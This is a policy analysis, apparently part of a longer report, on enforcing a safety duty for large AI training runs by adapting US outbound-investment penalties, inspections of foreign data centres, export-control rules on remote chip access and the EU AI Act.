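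A wilful violation of the 2024 rule can also be a crime. Treasury may refer such cases to the Attorney General, and IEEPA sets the maximum sentence at a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Treasury may void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell.

The COINS Act's penalty section (U.S. Code, *Penalties*, 2026, section 4587) keeps the civil amounts and forced divestment and lets the Attorney General seek court orders, but it lists no criminal penalty. The 2026 proposal also drops the criminal language, according to the National Law Review. The proposal is not retroactive, according to Dechert, so an earlier wilful violation could presumably still lead to prosecution. The Act puts the burden of proof on Treasury in enforcement actions over prohibited deals.

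A safety law needs only limited criminal liability. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, which covers a developer that files a false count of operations. The existing offense does not cover an executive who knows that a training run needs a safety case and starts it without filing anything. A prison sentence would suit that conduct better than a fine that shareholders pay. A careless forecast or a late update should lead only to civil penalties.

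Treasury already gives credit to investors who report their own violations, and the COINS Act makes this compulsory for prohibited deals. In its letter, the investor must set out the facts, explain why it believes it broke the rule, and propose a way to reduce the harm. A safety law could use the same three parts, but it should give a developer credit only if the developer stops using the model when it reports, because reporting does little to reduce the danger while staff go on using the model.

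### Applying the penalties to a training run

Suppose the Gulf subsidiary negotiates a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour instead of the $2.50 assumed so far. The run's 216 million chip-hours then cost about $432 million. If the law treats that sum as the value of the transaction, the maximum penalty is about $864 million.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on the price per chip-hour. It would be $1.08 billion at $2.50, but only about $173 million at the subsidised price of 40 cents considered earlier. A developer that owned its chips would pay no rent, so lawyers could argue for years about what the transaction was worth. The statute should avoid this by defining the value as the number of chip-hours used multiplied by a standard price that the regulator publishes every year.

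Treasury has imposed a penalty of this size. In June 2025 its sanctions office, OFAC, imposed the statutory maximum of $215,988,868 on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm that had managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Hits Venture Capital Firm With Maximum Penalty For Russia Sanctions Violations* (2025) explains that OFAC considered the conduct egregious and that GVA had not disclosed it voluntarily.

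OFAC's published guidelines use those two questions to find a starting amount, which it then adjusts. For a single violation worth $432 million, the starting amounts would be:

| | Disclosed voluntarily | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | $432 million | $864 million |
| Not egregious | $188,850 | $377,700 |

OFAC designed this scheme for companies that may commit hundreds of violations through small payments, so the penalties in the lower row add up. A training run might count as only one violation, so the answer to one question would decide whether the penalty is substantial or less than the cost of two hours of computing.

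A safety law needs intermediate penalties. For example, it could impose a modest daily penalty for a late notice and a share of the run's cost for a safety case with serious gaps. It could reserve the full amount for a developer that trained without any safety case.

Even the maximum penalty of $864 million would deter a developer only if the chance of being caught were high enough. At $2 per chip-hour, the Gulf cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so leaving it idle for a 45-day waiting period would cost $216 million, a quarter of the maximum penalty. A developer that cared only about money would wait if it saw more than a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum. If it expected to pay half the maximum, roughly as Amidi did, the chance would have to exceed one in two.

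### What replaces divestment

When an investor has to divest, selling the shares ends the link that Treasury objected to, but selling the weights of an unsafe model would only pass the hazard to someone else. Deleting the weights is a better remedy, and the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models built with its users' pictures.

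It is hard to prove that no copy of a deleted model survives. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Deletion also destroys evidence that the regulator may need, and it leaves in place any smaller models that the developer has already trained on the model's answers.

The law should therefore let the regulator freeze a model before deciding what to do with it:

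1. The developer stops all use of the model and moves the weights to sealed storage that two people, one of them from outside the company, must open together.
2. It lists every copy, every person who had access and every model trained on the outputs.
3. It submits the missing safety case within a fixed time.
4. If the regulator rejects the case, the developer deletes the weights and any distilled models that share the danger.

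A regulator can encourage cooperation by offering to waive part of a penalty. CFIUS, which reviews inbound investment, describes a settlement in which a foreign buyer agreed to sell a subsidiary and pay an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS might waive once the parties completed the sale and other remedies. A safety regulator could likewise suspend half of an $864 million penalty until an auditor had checked the list of copies. These measures don't help if the developer has already published the weights, so the freeze has to come quickly.

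### The enforcement record so far

By May 2025, Treasury was already contacting investors about notifications they had filed, according to lawyers quoted in Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025). But the Amidi penalty is the only one Treasury has announced, although it has received about 100 notifications in 21 months.

Treasury found the Amidi deal through its own market monitoring. It can also use information from other agencies, public sources and tips, and it can issue subpoenas, as the National Law Review notes. The COINS Act now requires Treasury to set up a process to identify unreported transactions where information is reasonably available (U.S. Code, *Notification on Investments*, 2026, section 4582).

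The case still took 15 months from the investment to the penalty. At that pace, a developer that started the Gulf run on 1 June 2028 without a notice would pay in September 2029, a year after finishing the model. One penalty is also almost no evidence of how many violations Treasury misses.

Finding 27 reviewers who can judge a containment plan would be harder than paying them. At $300,000 each, the 27 estimated earlier for 40 covered runs would cost about $8 million a year. The U.S. Code's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025) authorises $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years, although Congress has to appropriate the money separately. It also lets the President appoint up to 15 people directly, outside the usual hiring procedures.

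### Checking a data centre abroad

Unreported investments often leave traces in company registers and commercial databases, but training runs don't, so a regulator has to look for chips, electricity use and computer records.

Checks can start most easily with chips. Commerce has required licences to export advanced AI chips to several Gulf states since 2023, and the applications identify the buyer and the quantity. The new statute should let Commerce share these records with the safety regulator.

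Satellite images can then show whether the site could run that many chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as in the Norwegian example, the Gulf cluster needs 140 megawatts. An analyst who estimated this from the cooling equipment and substations might be wrong by 30 per cent either way. That would still imply between 70,000 and 130,000 chips, enough for 2.2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a rough estimate is enough to justify questions about a site this large.

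Electricity bills help to test the answers. Over 90 days, the cluster would use about 302 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reported a run of only 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, that run would account for about 88 gigawatt-hours. The developer would have to show what the chips did with the other 214, and records of customer traffic could confirm an innocent explanation.

The most direct evidence comes from the training itself. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposes that chips occasionally record snapshots of the weights they hold, while the developer keeps a record of the data and settings used. An inspector then repeats a short stretch of training between two snapshots and checks that the result matches the later one. Repeating one thousandth of the Gulf run would take 216,000 chip-hours and cost $432,000. The match will not be exact,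 because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance first. The inspector should also work on site, since taking snapshots away would create more copies that could be stolen.

This method confirms the run the developer disclosed. It cannot detect a second run on chips the inspector does not know about, so the counts of chips and electricity still matter.

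### Where the host country's law gets in the way

American officials cannot inspect a building in the Gulf without the host government's consent, and a US subpoena does not bind a local operator with no American presence. The regulator can get the subsidiary's training logs through its Delaware parent, but perhaps not the operator's power meter readings or visitor records.

Host-country law may forbid even the parent's disclosure. A 1968 French statute, which could affect the laboratory in Paris, makes it a crime to send commercial or technical documents abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026) reports that China expanded its measures against foreign sanctions in the second quarter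 of 2026. A Gulf government might classify the data centre as a security site.

Such laws do not automatically excuse a company in an American court. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the French statute did not stop US judges from ordering a party to produce evidence, though those judges must weigh the foreign country's interests. The company can then face punishment in one country for obeying the other. Such punishment is unfair to a developer that had no warning, and it may still not produce the records.

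It is better to settle access before the developer chooses a site. The safety case for pretraining should include the operator's written agreement to inspections, the host government's consent and a legal opinion that the parent may send the logs to the United States. If the developer cannot obtain these, the regulator should object to the site during the 45-day wait, while the developer can still train elsewhere.

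Export controls already shift the risk of a refusal in this way. Commerce officials visit foreign buyers to check how they use American goods. Under a policy of October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, Commerce begins adding the buyer to a list that restricts its purchases. After another 60 days, it moves towards much tighter restrictions. The buyer suffers for its government's decision, but Commerce no longer has to keep allowing sales to a site it cannot inspect. A 120-day wait would be too long for a safety law, since the Gulf run would be over by then. If the host government turns an inspector away, the inspector should be able to require a pause within days.

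An allied government might prefer to send its own inspectors and share the results. The regulator could accept that where the inspectors are competent and independent, but in the Gulf a state fund may own part of the data centre, so the government would be checking its own investment. Joint visits would reduce this problem, but they would also encourage allies to ask for the same access in the United States. If Congress wanted American inspectors in Abu Dhabi or Paris, it would have to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into data centres in Texas.

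## Foreign projects that the duty cannot reach

A regulator can inspect a training run abroad only if the law covers someone behind it. Suppose a Gulf state fund builds a second data centre next to the one the Delaware group uses. The fund buys 100,000 accelerators with its own money, hires local managers and engineers, and trains a model with 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The model is as large as the Delaware group's and may be just as dangerous. But no US person owns or directs the project, so the fund has no obligations under the 2024 rule or under a safety duty adapted from it.

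Congress could pass a law that covers the fund anyway, but courts might struggle to enforce it. American antitrust law applies to foreign cartels that raise prices in the United States, and the cartels' American customers, and often American assets, give courts a way to enforce it. A fund that trains a model for its own government may have neither in that business, and its government would probably tell it to ignore a court order.

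### Projects with some American involvement

Other foreign projects involve Americans, but not in a role that carries the duty. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and American funds hold some of its shares. The 2024 rule exempts most purchases of listed shares. A safety law has no reason to treat these shareholders more strictly, because they cannot observe or stop a training run.

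Suppliers know more about a foreign project than shareholders do. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the American company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concerns. Oracle would have supplied as many chips as the Gulf run uses, and Tencent would have decided what to train on them. The adapted duty would have required Oracle to ask Tencent a fixed set of questions, but nobody would have had to produce a safety case.

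American engineers without authority over a training run are in a similar position. In all these cases, Congress could at least require the Americans to report what they know, without claiming any power over the foreign developer. For the Gulf fund's project, it could require this only of the company that sold the chips.

The investment rule makes wholly foreign projects more common. If Treasury keeps American money out of Chinese AI companies, those companies are less likely to have an American parent company or director who would owe a safety duty.

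### Two projects financed at home

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a 2024 interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese media company 36Kr, Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips. Training its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold for even the short report proposed here. A model trained with forty times as many operations would pass the main threshold of 10^26, but no American would have to write a safety case for it.

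The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, part of a government research council, published Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The money came from Abu Dhabi, but the institute trained the model on Amazon's cloud service, using up to 4,096 chips at a time, so the project had an American supplier. An American executive asked to approve a similar but much larger run would owe the smaller duty to notify and withhold approval, so funding from a project's own country doesn't by itself put the project out of reach.

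Chinese developers can also draw on state money. Government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though most of it probably came in the later years. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI.

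### The size of the gap

The same index counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Counting only these two countries, almost two fifths of the models came from outside the United States. But the index counts a small specialised model the same as a leading language model, so its totals are a poor guide to who conducts the largest training runs.

Estimates based on computation are very different. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that assumes American developers have roughly 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers. That would give American developers about 94 per cent of the two countries' total. The figure is only a rough guide, because Heffernan writes for a trading-news site and gives little detail on the method.

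ChinaTalk's model supports the view that China has much less compute. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies were renting frontier-usable compute abroad equal to 1.2 million H100 chips. It believes this was a third of all the frontier-usable compute China had access to, which would put the total at about 3.6 million. That total is about three times what ChinaTalk says Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative.

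The 3.6 million chips would still fill 36 clusters the size of the Gulf one. Even if Chinese companies used nine tenths of them to serve customers and run experiments, the rest could carry out three runs of 3.1 × 10^26 operations every 90 days. A safety law for US persons would therefore cover most of the computation behind the largest models but still miss a dozen or more very large runs a year.

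Whether the duty applies depends more on a developer's nationality than on where its laboratory is. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent, Alphabet, would owe the duty for DeepMind's training runs. The duty would not reach developers with no American parent or management, such as DeepSeek and, from what is publicly known of its ownership, the French company Mistral. Mistral has American investors, but they do not hold a majority.

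The gap in abilities is smaller than the gap in compute. On Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464 in March 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, users would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. Arena measures users' preferences, not how much a model could help an attacker. Heffernan also mentions a joint US-UK assessment that found Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

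### Chip supply and the remote-access rule

A law can reach a foreign project through its chips instead of its people. US export controls apply to advanced accelerators wherever they are, including many that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can bind a foreign data-centre operator with no American owner. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power to limit computing that companies rent remotely.

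Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around these restrictions through data centres in third countries. Officials at Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

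A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

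The requirement continues after the chips are delivered. If a foreign operator buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

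Under the knowledge test, as in the 2024 investment rule, a supplier that is aware of a high probability of restricted use counts as knowing of it. BIS expects the supplier to obtain details of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one, as National Law Review (2026) explains.

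This presumption is a useful precedent for the one proposed earlier for joint-venture partners who cannot obtain a chip count. BIS applies it to sellers, who can refuse to ship until they get an answer. A partner with a veto over the computing budget has similar leverage.

**The limit.** BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length.

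A multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations because it is one multiplication and one addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,832 using the unrounded speed. The limit is 12 million TPP in total, across one data centre or several that share work as a single system. A restricted customer therefore reaches it with roughly 760 H100s (12 million ÷ 15,832). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the figure at 334 for Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

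TPP measures speed, whereas the thresholds in the investment rule and in the adapted duty apply to the total number of operations in a training run. To compare them, a drafter has to multiply speed by the length of the run. At 40 per cent of their peak, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

| Training run | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, the proposed threshold for biological sequences | 38 days |
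| 10^25 operations, the proposed threshold for a short report | 380 days |
| 10^26 operations, the proposed general threshold | 10 years |
| The Gulf run, 3.1 × 10^26 operations | 32 years |

A Chinese company that stays within the limit at one data centre could not train a leading language model there in any useful time, but in less than six weeks it could train a biological model that would need a safety case under the adapted duty. A limit on speed therefore works poorly for small, specialised models, even though BIS has set it low. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS has now formally withdrawn, would have let each customer receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence.

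### What the chip rule leaves out

The remote-access rule denies computing power to certain customers but contains no safety duty. Suppose a Chinese laboratory and a French one each rent 10,000 H100s in Norway. The supplier needs a licence to serve the Chinese laboratory, however carefully that laboratory tests its models. The French laboratory can train without any tests, and the rule will not affect it unless it trains or supplies models for companies from the restricted countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule covers that case.

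The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company in Beijing could rent them remotely without BIS approval. The adapted duty would not apply either, because the customer is not a US person and no part of the training happens abroad. This gap is easy to close, since Congress has full authority over training in the United States. The matching duty for domestic runs should apply to anyone who trains there, whatever their nationality.

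Elsewhere, the rule may be less strict in practice than it looks. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content. A company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides 69 per cent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs two of the largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of that computing could continue without a licence. An outsider would find it hard to tell a recommender system from a training run.

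Smuggling weakens any control on chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by just over a month by the end of 2028. It also doubts whether Commerce will enforce the rule. The US has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

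A safety law could also use chip licences to reach a project with no US person in it. The Gulf fund would already need a US licence for its 100,000 accelerators. Commerce could grant it on condition that the fund writes a safety case before any run above 10^26 operations and lets inspectors check the site. If the fund broke these conditions, Commerce could block further chips, spare parts and technical support.

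Such conditions would work best with countries that want to keep buying American chips. They would not cover chips that a buyer already owns without conditions, and a buyer that disliked the terms could switch to Chinese chips. ChinaTalk estimates that about two thirds of China's frontier-usable compute does not come from rented data centres abroad.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, because BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export and supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. A condition on how a foreign customer trains its models would go further than the new rule, so Congress should authorise it expressly.

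BIS also claims that part of the restriction has applied since 2023 where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review notes that this will surprise companies that believed their leases were lawful. A safety condition should apply only to licences issued after the law takes effect.

### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers who offer a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. A Chinese or Gulf developer with no European office therefore has the same duties as a French one. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

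The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. The developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against intruders. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

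If the Gulf fund sold access to its model in Germany, these duties would apply in full. The fund would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass 10^25 operations, which could be before training ends. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that number, so the presumption would not apply to it, though the Commission could still designate it.

The fund can avoid the Act by keeping its models out of the EU. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld some of its multimodal Llama models because of regulatory uncertainty. A government that trains a model for its army or intelligence service has no reason to sell it in Europe, and the Act excludes military and national security uses anyway. The Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could generally avoid the duties for as long as it used its model only internally.

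Published weights are harder to control. If the fund put its model on a public website, Europeans could download it within hours, and withdrawing it from the European market would not remove their copies. The Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with part of this problem. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europe takes over the developer's duties. That company may be unable to meet them, because it did not choose the training data and has no records of the training run.

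Congress could add a similar provision to the adapted duty, so that nobody could sell access in the United States to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a safety case. This would give foreign developers with American customers a reason to prepare a safety case, and the regulator could enforce the provision against US cloud companies that host the model. But it would apply only when the developer wanted to sell, so it would not address the risks during training or projects that never come to market.

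### Parallel rules in allied countries

An ally can place the duty on its own nationals. France has authority over the laboratory in Paris, and Norway over developers in Norway, without the difficulty an American regulator would face.

The COINS Act encourages federal agencies to work with allies, but on similar outbound investment programmes, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021, and report by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding and does not block any investment; it is meant to find out whether the EU needs a rule.

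Even a strict European investment rule would not require anyone to test a model, so allies would have to copy the safety duty adapted from the Treasury rule. Congress could borrow the COINS Act's wording and direct the safety regulator to help allies do this.

If France adopted the duty, the Paris laboratory would file its notice and safety case with a French regulator. Its American chief executive would no longer have to disclose her employer's plans to a foreign government, because the two regulators could share the information directly. Recognizing equivalent foreign safety cases, as proposed, would give developers a practical reason to support such laws.

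The Gulf state is a harder partner because its government owns the fund it would have to regulate. The United States could make chip licences easier to obtain for countries that adopt the duty and allow outside inspectors. This would be a stronger incentive than diplomatic encouragement, but Commerce would have to be willing to slow sales to a country that let enforcement lapse.

China will not join a scheme that American allies run, so only Chinese law or an agreement with Beijing can reach a project like DeepSeek. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many generative AI services before companies offer them to the Chinese public. Those rules cover services and their content, and do not require a safety case for a training run. Beijing's reaction to the remote-access rule does not suggest that an agreement would be easy. A Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of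 "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA.

### The cost of acting first

Critics could say that a duty on US persons slows the developers most likely to obey the law and gives everyone else an advantage. The strength of this objection depends partly on how long the duty delays an American developer compared with how far ahead that developer is.

The Institute for Progress puts the overall American lead at around six and a half months, according to Heffernan. The proposed 45-day wait before pretraining would use up a little less than a quarter of that lead if the chips stood idle throughout. In the timetable for the Gulf run, the developer files early and loses no time. A regulator with a backlog could cause a longer delay, and even a 45-day delay would matter much more if the lead fell to two months. These risks are a reason to monitor the lead, but they do not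 justify dropping the duty while American developers conduct most of the largest runs.

Foreign competition also depends partly on American models. The same analysis found that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead by training on American models' answers without permission. China's embassy has rejected accusations of this kind against Moonshot as unfounded. If the analysis is right, better protection of models and their outputs would slow developers outside the duty as well as those inside it. A safety case that covers theft could therefore preserve some of the lead that the critics fear losing.

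The objection is stronger for harm than for competition. Even if American developers conduct 94 per cent of the largest training, the duty would not necessarily remove 94 per cent of the danger. One foreign developer that publishes the weights of a model able to help with a biological weapon could cause the harm that all the American safety cases were meant to prevent. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this possibility is not remote.

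The early warning that Pilz, Heim and Brown expect from the developers with the most chips would still help in that case. If foreign developers are about six months behind when an American developer's tests reveal the dangerous ability, health agencies and software companies have roughly that long to prepare. They could, for example, tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders or repair the software flaws that the model found. They would have that time only if the developer had to report the results to a regulator and the regulator could share them before the model's release.
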